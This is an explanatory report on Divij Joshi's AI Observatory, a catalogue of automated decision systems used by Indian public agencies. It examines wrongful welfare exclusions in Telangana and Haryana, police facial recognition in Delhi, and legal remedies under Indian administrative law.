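# Divij Joshi's Mozilla Fellowship and the AI Observatory for India

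## What was the fellowship, and what did the AI Observatory contain?

The AI Observatory is an online project about the software that Indian public agencies use to make decisions about people, or to help officials make them. Divij Joshi, an Indian lawyer and researcher, built it through a fellowship from Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, and launched it in December 2020. It contains a database of automated systems in government, an analysis of the harm they do, and proposals for holding the agencies that run them accountable. It is separate from the OECD's AI observatory.

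Joshi earned his law degree from the National Law School of India University, Bangalore, in 2016, according to Bot Populi's *Divij Joshi*, an author page at an online magazine. He joined a litigation practice in Bombay and then became a research fellow, working on the law and policy of technology, cities and the environment. He next held the Mozilla fellowship, and afterwards began a doctorate in law at University College London, supervised by Michael Veale. According to CSaP's *Divij Joshi*, a profile from a science policy centre in Cambridge, he also led the research for an international project on algorithmic accountability in the public sector.

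Mozilla opened applications for its 2019-20 fellowships in the spring of 2019, with a first deadline of 8 April. It especially wanted people whose work fitted its goal for that year, "better machine decision making", meaning AI designed with responsibility and ethics in mind. Fellows received funding, mentorship and access to Mozilla's network for ten months, from October 2019 through July 2020. Applicants chose among three tracks. One placed activists inside human rights or civil society organisations, and another let scientists stay at their own institutions. Joshi held a fellowship on the third, tech policy, which was for people who study how technology and public policy affect each other and who propose legal or governmental remedies. One project Mozilla suggested to applicants, a "digital bill of rights" against invasive facial recognition, is close to what he ended up doing.

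### Automated decisions, Aadhaar and the right to information

An automated decision-making system (ADMS) is software that makes an official decision or produces an output on which an official then acts. Joshi uses nearly the same definition in *Automated Administration*, a chapter on Indian administrative law that is separate from the Observatory. A fraud score therefore counts as automated decision-making even if a civil servant signs the final letter. The definition also covers a lot of software that few people would now call AI, including rule-based systems, which Joshi says first appeared in Indian tax and healthcare administration in the 1980s.

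One example in his chapter works by a fixed rule. In 2015 the Election Commission of India began linking its voter rolls to Aadhaar, the national identity database, to remove duplicate entries. The software compared Aadhaar data with the personal details on the rolls. If one Aadhaar record matched more than one voter record, the software treated the voter record as a duplicate to be removed. The rule is simple, but petitioners later complained in court that the commission had never made the algorithm public.

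A machine learning system instead derives its own patterns from past data and applies them to new cases. Joshi's example is the fraud detection system in the public health insurance scheme that the Indian government launched in 2018, mainly for poor households. The system analyses the images, documents and clinical notes submitted with each claim and flags claims that look suspicious. A flagged claim can be investigated and then rejected. The health authority has published the general techniques the system uses, but not the basis on which it flags a claim.

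Aadhaar is a 12-digit number that the Indian government issues to residents and links to their fingerprints, iris scans and photograph. Since each person should have only one, agencies use it to match a person's records across databases, as the Election Commission did. When the records disagree, the person can lose money. *How to hold algorithms accountable in India* (Rebelo, 2025) treats mismatches and delayed wages in Aadhaar-based payments as a form of digital exclusion.

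The Right to Information (RTI) Act of 2005 lets Indian citizens request records from a public authority. The authority must normally reply within 30 days, but it can refuse on grounds that include national security and commercial confidence. The Act is one of the few ways for people studying government software to get internal documents, and it can be slow. Two weeks before the Observatory's launch, researchers published minutes of the official group that handled data from Aarogya Setu, the government's Covid-19 contact tracing app. The researchers had obtained the minutes under the Act "with considerable difficulty", according to Janata Weekly's *The Mystery Behind the Aarogya Setu App*.

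### The database, the harm analysis and the proposals

The Mozilla Foundation's announcement of the project described the database as a comprehensive catalogue of the more than 70 ADMS that Indian public agencies were using. Its examples were predictive policing in Delhi (software that uses crime data to forecast where offences will happen), smart city systems in Bengaluru and welfare algorithms in the southern state of Telangana. The Foundation did not explain in the announcement how Joshi found the systems or what qualified one for inclusion. It is therefore hard to judge whether the catalogue was comprehensive, since 70 systems could be most of those then in use or a small part of them.

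More detail on the entries comes from *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector* (2024), a survey of public algorithm registers around the world for the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body. The survey credits the Observatory with 65 systems and 13 variables, meaning 13 kinds of information about each system. Among them are:

- the system's name, and a description of what it does;
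- its status, for example whether it is a pilot or in regular use;
- the technique behind it;
- whether the agency built it or brought in an outside developer, and who that developer was.

The site also has a glossary. The small gap between 65 systems and "more than 70" may come from entries that Joshi merged or removed after 2020, or from a different way of counting.

The Observatory is mid-sized for such a register, with fairly few variables per entry. In the same survey, a British register run by the Public Law Project, a legal charity, had 55 systems and 12 variables, while a Colombian university's had 113 systems and 40 variables. The field for the outside developer is valuable because a researcher can use a company's name to find tenders, contracts and product brochures that the agency itself does not publish. Only about ten of the 75 active registers in the survey name the companies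 involved. Amnesty International (2024) later did something similar with Samagra Vedika, Telangana's system for checking welfare eligibility, by studying the kind of software that a private firm, Posidex Technologies, supplies for it.

Joshi built the site with others. The survey lists Padmini Ray Murray as project lead, along with the design group Design Beku and people who did the illustration, animation, typesetting and web development.

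Mozilla named surveillance and profiling, dispossession, and discrimination among the categories in the harm analysis. It did not define dispossession, but its example of people whom a system locked out of welfare seems to fit that category. The analysis includes in-depth case studies of police use of facial recognition without legal authority, Samagra Vedika, and the use of Aarogya Setu to decide who could travel. The proposals are grouped under transparency and accountability. Joshi wanted both written into law so that citizens and independent watchdogs could find out when a system was going wrong and hold the agency or company behind it responsible.

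Mozilla's announcement misleadingly refers to decisions that India's "federal government" is automating, but the systems it mentions span several levels of government. Telangana's welfare algorithms belong to the state and Bengaluru's smart city systems to the city. Aarogya Setu was a national app, and the Delhi police, unusually for an Indian force, answer to the national home ministry. This matters to anyone who wants to challenge a decision, because an RTI request has to go to the authority that holds the records.

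### The launch and "Reclaiming AI Futures"

Joshi launched the Observatory on 18 December 2020 at "Automated Republic", an online event hosted by the Centre for Internet and Society (CIS), an Indian research organisation, and Hasgeek, a Bangalore events company. The programme in Hasgeek's *Automated Republic* had two panels. Joshi moderated the hour-long panel on the Observatory, with Vidushi Marda of the free-expression group Article 19, Ray Murray of Design Beku, and Arindrajit Basu of CIS.

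Basu then moderated a longer session on algorithmic accountability in practice. The speakers were Joshi, the independent lawyers Anton Ekker and Vrinda Bhandari, Cori Crider of the British legal group Foxglove, and Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy organisation in Berlin. At least half of them came from outside India. The organisers wanted activists, journalists and lawyers to compare methods for understanding and resisting harmful systems.

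The fellowship was probably over by the time of the launch. The term in Mozilla's call ended in July 2020, and a Mozilla Foundation newsletter covering December 2020 and January 2021 lists the launch as the work of a "former fellow". The project's announcement still called Joshi a Mozilla Fellow.

The Observatory also had an artistic offshoot, "Reclaiming AI Futures". Joshi's *Reclaiming AI Futures* (2020) called for contributions through the Centre for Internet and Society (CIS) on 9 November 2020, some weeks before the Observatory's launch. CIS was to help Joshi edit and finalise a publication, and he was paying for the work himself. The project appeared as an online exhibit rather than a volume of essays. CIS's *Reclaiming AI Futures* (2021) announced a session on 23 November 2021 where the contributors would discuss it.

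The exhibit has seven contributions in several forms, including written essays. A union of IT workers and an arts collective made a piece for Twitter about AI and economic planning. Brindaalakshmi K. wrote speculative fiction in English and Tamil, diane daayan made a roleplaying game, and Vishal Kumaraswamy made two video essays about datasets. Joshi had asked the contributors to reflect on where AI in India was heading and to imagine other directions for it. The exhibit is best read as a companion to the database, since it doesn't provide evidence about particular government systems.

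### What a catalogue can establish

A catalogue like Joshi's is good evidence that a system exists, that a particular agency runs it, and that officials have given a certain purpose for it. This was useful in India in 2020 because it is difficult to question a system, or to file a useful RTI request about it, without knowing that it exists. At the launch, Joshi complained of "a disturbing lack of recognition or regulation" of the systems in use.

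A catalogue is much weaker evidence of how well a system works. An entry could record that the Election Commission used software to find duplicate voters through Aadhaar, but not how many voters were removed from the rolls. For that, Joshi's chapter relies on a report that about 3 million people were removed in Telangana, and on a court petition that gives figures of almost 2.7 million there and 1.9 million in neighbouring Andhra Pradesh. These numbers are not an error rate, because some of the deleted records may have been real duplicates. To find out how many were not, someone would have to trace the people behind a sample of the deletions.

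Nearly all such registers share this weakness. *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector* found none that recorded the quality of a system's data or who had benefited or been harmed, and only the British government's own records included performance measures. The survey does not list the Observatory among the registers that record where a system's data comes from, whether the data is personal, or whether the system could discriminate.

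The survey also cites a more general criticism of registers from the researchers Cath and Jansen, who warn against "romanticising the register as a governance solution", because a voluntary list can make a government look open while leaving the most pressing problems alone. They are criticising registers that cities keep about themselves, so the objection applies less to Joshi, who had no reason to flatter the agencies he listed. But an outsider can list only what has already become public through official documents, vendors, the press or the courts, so the most secretive systems are the most likely to be missing. Official registers are not necessarily more complete. Dutch auditors found in 2024 that only 5% of the AI systems that central government bodies reported to them were in the public register.

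The register's entries may also be out of date. The survey counted India among the places with an active register in 2024, but an entry on a pilot from 2020 may describe a system that has since grown or closed.

The number of entries in the database is a poor measure of how much harm automated decisions have done in India. A listed system has not necessarily hurt anyone, and one that has hurt many people still counts as a single entry. Evidence of harm has to come from the case studies and from what journalists, courts and other investigators have found about the same systems.

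## What is known about the policing, welfare and identity systems it examined?

### Facial recognition and crime mapping

The Delhi police got facial recognition software in 2018 to look for missing children, after the city's High Court directed them to. The police told the court that year that the software was 2% accurate, and by 2019 its accuracy had fallen below 1%. A government ministry acknowledged that the software couldn't reliably distinguish boys from girls. The police nonetheless found other uses for it. In December 2019 they reportedly screened people arriving at a rally held by the prime minister against faces filmed at earlier protests, and in February 2020 they confirmed in an RTI reply that they used the software in investigations. This account is from the Pulitzer Center's *As AI Took Over Policing in Delhi, Who Bore the Brunt?* (2025), an investigation with the Indian news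 site The Wire.

To identify someone, an officer takes a face from a photograph or a frame of CCTV footage, and the software compares it with every face in a police database. It returns a list of possible matches with a similarity score for each, and the officer chooses among them. The Delhi police treat any score above 80% as a positive result. They say they need corroborating evidence for lower scores.

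The chance that a match is the right person depends on how many faces the software has searched as well as on the score, so a score of 80% does not mean an 80% chance. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Surveillance in India*, a review by the digital rights group SFLC.in, the Delhi police linked their cameras to a database of 300,000 suspects before Independence Day in 2025. If the software wrongly matched a face to only one in every 10,000 strangers, a search of that database for someone who wasn't in it would still produce about 30 false matches.

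The police said they had used the software in more than 750 of the 758 cases from the February 2020 riots in north-east Delhi. One of the accused, whom the Pulitzer Center investigation calls Ali, spent over four and a half years in jail before he was granted bail. His lawyer says the police matched him to a stone-thrower in a bystander's video who was wearing different clothes. The Wire examined the court papers of at least 50 accused people and found no case where the police had held an identification parade, in which a witness tries to pick the suspect out of a group.

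According to media reports, more than 80% of the riot cases decided so far ended in acquittal or discharge. This suggests that the police often had little evidence beyond the software's output. The figure isn't an error rate for the software, because courts acquit people for many reasons.

Mozilla called the police's use of facial recognition "extralegal" when it announced the Observatory. The word is accurate if it means "not authorised by law" rather than "illegal". India's Supreme Court held in 2017 that privacy is a fundamental right, and that the state may intrude on it only if the intrusion has a basis in law, serves a necessary purpose, is proportionate and has procedural safeguards. The Delhi police have admitted that they sought no legal opinion before buying facial recognition software and that no specific rule governs its use.

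The police answer that the technology serves public safety and that the law already lets an investigating officer "explore all possible information" to identify an offender. This is a reasonable argument for checking a suspect's photograph, which detectives did long before they had software, but a much weaker one for scanning a crowd, where most people have no connection to any offence.

The legal position had changed little by 2026. SFLC.in found no dedicated statute on facial recognition in its review of 2025, and said the police relied on general powers that do not provide for continuous biometric surveillance. India's data protection law of 2023 allows the government to exempt its own agencies on grounds such as public order. Global Voices' *India's race to adopt AI sparks a deeper question* (2026) describes the wider framework as soft guidelines, data protection rules and an ethics bill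 that parliament had not passed, and says there is no duty to assess a system before using it. The courts have not set rules in the riot cases either, as judges granting bail left the reliability of the video evidence to be decided at trial.

Delhi police have kept using facial recognition at protests. In July 2026 they identified over 2,500 people with criminal records at Jantar Mantar, the city's main protest site, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Delhi Police Use Facial Recognition to Identify Over 2,500 at Jantar Mantar* (2026). The summary does not establish how many of those matches were correct.

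Crime mapping software looks for clusters in the times and locations of recorded offences and suggests where officers should patrol. Delhi's version is called the Crime Mapping, Analytics and Predictive System. Smart Prahari, developed by a police officer and used in Washim, in the western state of Maharashtra, finds patterns in the reports that police file when they register a crime, and proposes patrol routes. Some newer tools also score people. Police in Akola, also in Maharashtra, rate repeat offenders by their convictions and location, then patrol more heavily where those with high scores live.

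Predictive policing tools learn from police records, which reflect where the police looked for crime as well as where it happened. More patrols in a neighbourhood produce more recorded offences there, and the software can then recommend still more patrols. Research by the policy scholar Jai Vipra found that areas of Delhi where Muslims made up a larger share of the population had more police stations per resident. Context, a news site, reported in 2023 that Muslims, Dalits and Indigenous people are arrested and jailed at higher rates than others. These findings are good reason to expect biased predictions, but they don't measure the bias of any particular system. Bhandari and Jain write in *Use of AI and technology in law enforcement* that the evidence on whether CCTV and facial recognition reduce crime is inconclusive. Bhandari had spoken at the Observatory's launch.

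### How Samagra Vedika decides who is eligible

Samagra Vedika also began with the police. Posidex built it in 2016 for the Hyderabad police, who wanted profiles of people of interest. Telangana tested it in its food programme that year, and by 2018 was using it in most of its welfare schemes. The fullest account is *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024), a Pulitzer Center investigation that Joshi co-wrote and Al Jazeera published.

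In the food programme, Samagra Vedika checks applicants for a food security card, also called a ration card, which entitles a poor household to subsidised grain. In a city, the household must earn less than 200,000 rupees a year (about $2,400). It must not own a four-wheeled vehicle or a business such as a shop, and no member may have a regular job. The system searches as many as 30 government databases for evidence that the household is ineligible, including records of vehicles, land, property and electricity connections.

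The databases have no common identifier that would make this easy. Names and addresses appear in different spellings, and some fields are missing. The system therefore uses entity resolution, which means deciding whether records in different databases belong to the same person. Amnesty International worked out the general procedure from public documents and from how such software normally operates:

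1. The software cleans the data and puts similar records into groups, so that it doesn't have to compare every record with every other. The state had more than 380 million records.
2. Within a group, it compares pairs of records and scores how alike they are. Samagra Vedika appears to use name and address along with date of birth, phone number and father's name.
3. It treats pairs that score above a threshold as the same person and joins their records into one profile.

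If the resulting profile breaks an eligibility rule, Samagra Vedika tags the claimant as ineligible. An official sees the result and makes the formal decision. The official can approve the claim anyway, but has to give reasons and evidence for doing so.

A low threshold joins records that belong to different people, so some eligible households lose benefits because of a stranger's property. Raising it reduces these errors but leaves more records of the same person unconnected, so some ineligible households still receive benefits. No threshold removes both kinds of error when the data is this messy. Amnesty International argues that the state has a financial reason to prefer wrongly joining records, since it has to show that the system saves money. In a presentation to the World Bank, Telangana's IT department listed savings first and mentioned false accusations only much later. This shows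 an incentive, but the threshold the state actually set is not public.

In Bismillah Bee's case, a bad match led to a refusal. Bee, a widow who was 67 when the investigation came out, peels garlic for a living and shares three rooms in a Hyderabad slum with 12 relatives. The state cancelled her card in 2016. Officials left her renewal application pending for about four years and rejected it in 2021 on the grounds that the family had a car. Samagra Vedika had wrongly matched her husband Syed Ali, a rickshaw puller with cancer, to a car owner called Syed Hyder Ali.

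A rule requiring identical names would not have matched the two men. But it would have missed any real car owner whose middle name was absent from one database, which is the sort of problem entity resolution is meant to solve. It isn't clear what besides the names linked the two men, because the state refused to release the source code or data formats.

With help from ASEEM, a local non-profit, Bee got the car's registration number and found its real owner. Officials accepted that the algorithm had made a mistake but refused her again, saying her family's income was too high, which the investigation found was also untrue. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output instead of weighing the evidence, may explain the first refusal but not the second, which looks more like officials being unwilling to reverse their decision. Bee said no official ever came to her home, although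 the rules still required physical verification.

### How often is it wrong?

Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million food security cards between 2014 and 2019 and rejected 142,086 new applications, all without notice. SQ Masood, an activist at ASEEM, challenged the cancellations in court. The state's High Court dismissed the case because the Covid-19 lockdown had ended, as the Supreme Court of India (2022) noted when it took up the appeal. In April 2022 the Supreme Court ordered the state to check all the cancelled cards in the field. The judges told the state that it could not cancel cards before verification, according to Chowdhury (2022).

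The recheck is the best source of numbers on wrongful exclusion in Telangana, meaning the refusal or removal of a benefit from someone who is entitled to it:

| Stage of the recheck | Number |
|---|---|
| Cancelled cards covered by the order | about 1.9 million |
| Applications for re-verification | 491,899 |
| Applications processed by July 2022 | 205,734 |
| Applications approved | 15,471 |

The approvals come to 7.5% of the applications processed. The Pulitzer Center investigation concludes that the state wrongly rejected "at least" 7.5% of the cards, but the figures don't support a rate for all 1.9 million. There were only about a quarter as many applications as cancelled cards, and people chose whether to apply. Those who knew they were ineligible had little reason to, which would make the rate among applicants too high. It could also be too low, because some eligible people had probably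 died, moved or never heard about the recheck, and officials may have wrongly refused some applicants a second time.

It is also unclear how many of the cancellations Samagra Vedika caused. The count of 1.86 million starts in 2014, two years before the system existed. The Supreme Court's order concerned cancellations that followed a 2016 directive from the national government, and The News Minute reported that the state used 17 parameters to make them. We can be fairly confident that thousands of households lost cards they should have had, but no one yet knows what share of those losses came from bad matches.

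The state says that the system tags a vehicle or a house to the wrong person in less than 5% of cases, and that it has corrected most of these errors. The investigation treats the 7.5% as proof that the true error rate is higher, but that figure measures successful applications to get a card back, while the state's figure measures wrong tags.

Even if the state's figure is right, many of the system's flags could be wrong. For example, if 100 of 1,000 applicants own a car, and the system flags all 100 but also wrongly flags 5% of the other 900, then 45 of the 145 people flagged, nearly a third, have no car.

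Jayesh Ranjan, the senior official in the state's IT department, defended the system. He told Al Jazeera that the old in-person checks were "based on the discretion of officials, opaque and misused and led to corruption". Corrupt officials had diverted subsidies, and some claimants had lied about their circumstances. Returning to in-person checks would bring back some of those problems. But checking eligibility doesn't stop grain from going missing after it leaves the government's stores. Maher Bee, another Hyderabad woman whom the state refused over a car she didn't own, said she bought the scheme's rice from dealers who had siphoned it off.

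Ranjan also said that several departments had tested the system on samples and found "very high levels of accuracy". In South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024), he said it was up to 95% efficient at filtering out spurious applications, compared with 84% before. That figure measures how many ineligible people the state catches, and a system can improve on it while also refusing more eligible people. He added that Al Jazeera had highlighted only one wrongly excluded applicant, but the reporters had confirmed three wrong tags, and the state had approved 15,471 applications in the recheck.

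An independent test could settle some of this. In 2023, Amnesty International tried to use made-up records to test EntityMatch, the commercial product on which Samagra Vedika is based, but gave up because access cost too much. Even a completed test would have been imperfect, because the state's version differs from the commercial one.

### Telangana since the investigation

The High Court found in November 2023 that Maher Bee was eligible for a card, but only when the state next issued new ones. Bismillah Bee was still waiting in January 2024, and Masood told South First that the Supreme Court was still hearing the wider case. He also said the state had told the court that about a million people had reapplied, roughly twice the number in the 2022 data. The larger figure may be a count of people rather than households, or may include later applications.

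The government changed in December 2023, and within weeks the new administration was using the system to screen ration card applications. For the cards it issued in 2025, it seems to have relied more on a household survey from November 2024. The Siasat Daily's *Telangana govt to begin ration card distribution from March 1* reports that officials listed 668,000 eligible families and planned local meetings where people could object to the list. This is an improvement on cancelling cards without notice, whatever software the state used to check the list.

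Automated screening has continued in other schemes. In July 2026 an AI-based "360-degree" check found ineligible applicants for public housing in the town of Jammikunta, according to *ఏఐ చూస్తోంది.. జాగ్రత్త* (2026), a report in the Telugu newspaper Andhrajyothy. The state has long described Samagra Vedika's profiles as 360-degree views, so the check probably used the same system or a successor.

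Pressure to remove people from the rolls also continues. The Siasat Daily's *'So many free schemes'* (2026) reports that the High Court voiced concern in August 2026 about the cost of ineligible beneficiaries. Nine days later the chief minister launched new cards with QR codes for 10.5 million families, according to the Hindustan Times' *Telangana CM Reddy launches smart ration cards for 10.5 million families* (2026).

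### Haryana's Family ID

The evidence of error is stronger in the northern state of Haryana. Its Family ID, or Parivar Pehchan Patra, gives each family an eight-digit number and a profile covering births, deaths, property, jobs and income. The state began using it in 2020 to decide who qualified for welfare. Local operators enter a family's details, and the system uses Aadhaar to find the family's members in other government databases. If the databases don't establish the family's income, officials are supposed to visit. If the income still can't be established, the state estimates it with what it calls "logic-based artificial intelligence".

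According to the Pulitzer Center's *In India, an Algorithm Declares Them Dead* (2024), Haryana's chief minister admitted in August 2023 that 44,050 (70%) of the 63,353 people whose old-age pensions had stopped because of Family ID data were eligible. Unlike Telangana's 7.5%, the 70% figure covers everyone in a defined group and comes from the head of the government responsible. But it can't be applied to every pension the state stopped. Over three years Haryana stopped payments to 277,115 elderly people and 52,479 widows it had recorded as dead, and many of them had presumably died.

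Some of the errors were obvious. Dhuli Chand, aged 102, rode through the town of Rohtak in a mock wedding procession to convince officials that he was alive. Daya Kor, a widow, lost her pension because the database showed her and her nine-year-old granddaughter each earning 600,000 rupees a year. When her son tried to correct this, the office asked him for an income certificate, which he couldn't get without a correct Family ID.

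It is not known how many of these mistakes came from an algorithm and how many from typing errors, because the state didn't answer that question. The two causes would need different fixes. Haryana defends the database as a way to stop leakages and to deliver benefits without asking people for documents. The chief minister said the state had corrected most of the records, but The Tribune later reported on another living pensioner whom the system had marked as dead. An official blamed Aadhaar details that nobody had updated.

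### Aarogya Setu and the voter rolls

Aarogya Setu, an app the national government launched in April 2020, used Bluetooth to record when two users' phones were close together. The app combined this with location data and the user's answers about symptoms to estimate the risk of infection. Such an estimate can be useful as a private warning even if it is often wrong, but it becomes an official decision when a traveller needs a good result to board a train or plane. Bluetooth can detect a phone through a wall, so a traveller could get a poor result without having met anyone infected.

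According to Mozilla's summary of the case study, Joshi objected that the app made "opaque decisions about who can travel where". The summary does not give the number of people the app kept from travelling, so the case is better evidence of a missing safeguard than of widespread harm.

Joshi's 2022 chapter discusses the matching of voter rolls to Aadhaar, which Mozilla does not mention in its account of the Observatory. The Election Commission promised a "totally error-free" roll, but its method had a weakness similar to Samagra Vedika's, because two voters with similar details could look like one person registered twice.

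Joshi gives two figures for voters removed in Telangana, 3 million and 2.7 million, which probably describe largely the same deletions. A news report before the state election of December 2018 gave the 3 million figure and said that officials had not followed the established procedure. Srinivas Kodali, a transparency activist, alleged the 2.7 million figure in his petition to the Telangana High Court that year. A wrongly deleted voter may find out only at the polling station, too late to vote in that election.

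## What does Joshi argue the law should require?

The Mozilla Foundation announcement explains the purpose of the Observatory's two demands, transparency and accountability, but not what duties a statute should contain. Two of Joshi's later works give more detail. The first is *Algorithmic accountability for the public sector* (2021), a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now Institute and Open Government Partnership for which he led the research. It looked at how governments had tried to control their own systems. The second is his 2022 chapter, *Automated Administration*.

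### What the two duties would involve

A transparency requirement would oblige an agency to tell the public which systems it uses and how they work. Among the governments in the study, Amsterdam and Helsinki keep public registers, a Canadian directive sets requirements for source code, and French law requires agencies to explain the logic behind an algorithmic decision. Source code helps a programmer look for faults, but a widow who lost her ration card because the state believes she owns a car needs to know which car it has linked to her.

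Agencies often reply that openness would help people cheat. The study's researchers accepted that some secrecy is justified, for example about how a system recognises fraud, but warned against broad claims without evidence. When New York's city council considered a law on police surveillance technology, experts testified that the disclosures it would require were not detailed enough to help anyone game the systems.

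Accountability requires more than transparency, since Telangana could publish every detail of Samagra Vedika and still ignore complaints about it. The study uses the scholar Mark Bovens's definition, under which an agency must justify its conduct to a body that can impose consequences. The agency might have to give people notice and a hearing, let an outside inspector examine the system, or buy only from suppliers who accept liability for the system's faults.

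Joshi and his colleagues collected more than 40 policies from over 20 national and local governments, and interviewed officials and campaigners in six countries and two cities. Most of the governments had relied on voluntary measures or executive orders rather than statutes. The researchers concluded that binding law makes enforcement more consistent, especially when journalists and activists add pressure. Weaker measures had often disappointed. Agencies that had to assess a system's impact usually did so themselves, often without publishing the result, and few substantially involved the people affected.

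These findings weakly support Joshi's preference for legislation. Most of the policies dated from 2019 or later, so the researchers did not try to measure how well each one worked. They also acknowledged that they drew mainly on Europe and North America. The study's one Indian example is a 2020 Tamil Nadu policy that promotes conditions on the AI systems that agencies buy. The study is more useful as a guide to drafting a law than as evidence that a law would reduce wrongful exclusion in India.

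### Why privacy law is not enough

At the launch in December 2020, Joshi said government systems were developing in "a regulatory vacuum". In the chapter, he argues that Indian administrative law already limits them. The positions are compatible because India had no statute for automated decisions but did have general rules that apply to any official decision.

He had been working on the idea before the launch. In *‘Technological Due Process’*, a blog post from August 2020, Joshi (2020) asked what procedural safeguards an automated administration needs. The title comes from an article by the American legal scholar Danielle Citron, who argues that software blurs the difference between making a rule and applying it. An agency normally has to let the public see and comment on a general rule it makes, and has to give a person notice and a hearing when it applies a rule to them. A programmer who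 decides how closely two names must match is in effect making a rule for thousands of people, without either safeguard.

Indian courts and scholars had mostly treated government data systems as a matter of privacy. Joshi considers this too narrow, since privacy law mainly covers how an agency collects and uses personal data. An agency could hold accurate data with full legal authority and still stop someone's pension without explaining why.

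Administrative law, by contrast, is about how officials use their powers. In India it is largely uncodified. Judges have built it from English common law and from the constitution, above all the right to equality in Article 14. In *Tata Cellular v Union of India* (1994), the Supreme Court set out three grounds on which a court can review an official decision:

- **Illegality:** the official went beyond the law that gave them the power, or failed to give effect to it.
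- **Irrationality:** the decision was unreasonable, for instance because the official relied on irrelevant facts.
- **Procedural impropriety:** the official broke the rules of natural justice, which require an unbiased decision and a fair hearing.

Joshi applies these grounds to three systems: income tax assessment, the removal of duplicate voters, and fraud detection in public health insurance.

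### A tax law that leaves the criteria open

In 2019 the national government introduced "faceless" tax assessment, in which taxpayers no longer meet the officer who examines their return. Parliament wrote the scheme into the Income Tax Act the following year. One algorithm allocates cases for scrutiny and another examines draft assessment orders. Under the law, both should use "suitable technological tools, including artificial intelligence and machine learning". Neither the Act nor the tax board's rules specified what the tools may take into account, and the government had not published the algorithms or the data behind them when Joshi wrote.

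Joshi argues that this may delegate power too vaguely. The Supreme Court has struck down laws that gave officials no guidance on how to use their powers. "Machine learning" is the name of a technique, and a system that uses it could select a tax return based on almost any fact about the taxpayer.

A court might not go that far. Joshi relies on *Shreya Singhal v Union of India* (2015), which concerned a criminal ban on offensive online messages, so people risked prison under a law they couldn't interpret. A taxpayer's bill, by contrast, still depends on the detailed rules in the rest of the Act, whichever tool picked the file. The law also describes the allocation of cases as "randomised", which would leave little room for bias if true. But machine learning is of little use for allocating cases at random, so Joshi is right to ask what else the tool does.

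### Officials who follow the software

When the law gives discretion to an official, the official has to use it. They may not hand the decision to someone else, or follow a procedure so rigid that they can't consider the merits of the case. Lawyers call this the rule against fettering discretion. Joshi considers the rule clearly violated when software makes and carries out a decision alone.

Although a human usually signs the decision, Joshi argues that a signature doesn't prove anyone thought about the case, because of automation bias. He gives the example of deletions from the voter rolls. He says a simple calculation from the number of deletions and the time available shows that officials could not have considered each one properly.

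Joshi doesn't show the calculation. If 100 officers had shared the 2.7 million deletions alleged in Telangana, for example, each would have had 27,000. At five minutes per voter, that is 2,250 hours, or more than a year of full-time work. His inference is reasonable but not proven, because the result depends on how many staff helped and how long they had, and he gives neither.

The Election Commission told the Telangana High Court that its software was "not a decision making system" and deleted nobody on its own, according to the court's order in *Srinivas Kodali vs The Election Commission Of India* (Sharma, 2022). The commission said the software listed entries with similar personal details, and that registration officers then followed the legal procedure for correcting the roll. It also said it had suspended the collection and linking of Aadhaar numbers in August 2015, after an order from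 the Supreme Court.

This doesn't answer Joshi's point, because an official who approves a long list of probable duplicates without checking them has let the software decide, whatever the commission calls it. But the commission's account makes it less certain that matching against Aadhaar caused the deletions, since the software it described compared voters' entries with one another.

In April 2022, the High Court dismissed Kodali's requests for a log of the voter deletions, the software's source code and a forensic audit. It found no documentary proof that officials had deleted large numbers of voters, noted that the petition was four years old, and told anyone affected to apply to rejoin the roll. But the records it refused him were the most likely to contain that proof. Statements from individual voters could have shown that some deletions were wrong, but not how the software chose which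 voters to delete.

Joshi's chapter came out five months after this order but doesn't mention it. Kodali appealed, and in December 2022 the judges called the matter important, according to The Leaflet's *Supreme Court issues notice in petition alleging arbitrary deletion*. The Supreme Court of India's order in *Srinivas Kodali versus The Election Commission of India & Ors* (2022) only asks the other parties to respond, including on whether to excuse his late filing. The court does not appear to have ruled on the appeal since.

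Joshi also criticises an American decision, *State v Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed the use of COMPAS, a program that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. It did so partly because judges would consider the score without relying on it. Joshi objects that the court never made clear how the two differ. He describes *Loomis* as a bail case when it was about a prison sentence, but the mistake doesn't affect his objection. A judge who has seen a "high risk" score may not know how much it influenced the sentence, and an appeal court has even less information.

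Automation bias is a tendency, so a court would still need evidence that it had affected a particular group of decisions. The most useful evidence would be how often officials override the software and how long they spend on each case. If officials accepted 99.9% of flags after a few seconds each, it would be hard to argue that they had used their discretion. An agency could collect these figures without revealing any source code.

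### Irrelevant facts in a fraud model

Indian courts can also strike down a decision that is "in outrageous defiance of logic or moral standards", or that rests on irrelevant facts. The test comes from the English *Wednesbury* case. Joshi applies it to the health insurance scheme's fraud detection system, where a flag can lead to disciplinary action as well as a rejected claim.

This part of his argument is hypothetical. He imagines the system using a patient's social media activity or shopping habits, which have little to do with whether a medical claim is genuine. Joshi points out that some Indian lenders use social media data to judge borrowers, but he has no evidence that the health authority does. In its description of the system, the authority mentions only material submitted in the scheme.

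His second example, also invented, shows the legal problem better. Suppose the model learned that people with a certain disability were more likely to commit fraud. Even if the correlation were real, it would be very weak evidence that a particular disabled patient had cheated, and it would expose honest patients to suspicion because of a group they belong to. The health authority could reply that a flag only starts an investigation, in which an investigator looks at proper evidence. That is a good answer only if investigators often clear the people who are flagged.

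The advocate Paras Sharma, in *The Ghost in the Administrative Machine*, doubts that courts can use the *Wednesbury* test to review decisions made by machine learning systems. A judge reviewing an ordinary decision can ask for the official's notes and see whether the reasoning makes sense. The nearest equivalent in a machine learning system is a set of statistical weights, which the judge can't read as reasons. Sharma suggests that the state should have to use a simpler model if one would be adequate. This rule would be useful for welfare, where the eligibility criteria are often simple enough to write down.

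### Bias and the right to be heard

The rule against bias usually applies to officials with a personal or financial interest in the outcome. Joshi wants to extend it to systems that learn from past discrimination, for example by caste or gender. The claimant has to show only that a reasonable person would think bias likely, not that there was actual bias. Joshi admits that even this will be hard to show while agencies keep the details of their systems secret.

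Sharma would shift the burden of proof to the state. Once a claimant had shown a pattern of exclusion or an unexplained refusal, the court would presume that the decision was arbitrary unless the state could explain it. Britain offers a partial precedent. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found South Wales Police's use of facial recognition unlawful, partly because the force could not show that the software was free of racial or gender bias. That finding relied on a specific legal duty on British public bodies to consider equality, so an Indian court would need a different legal basis.

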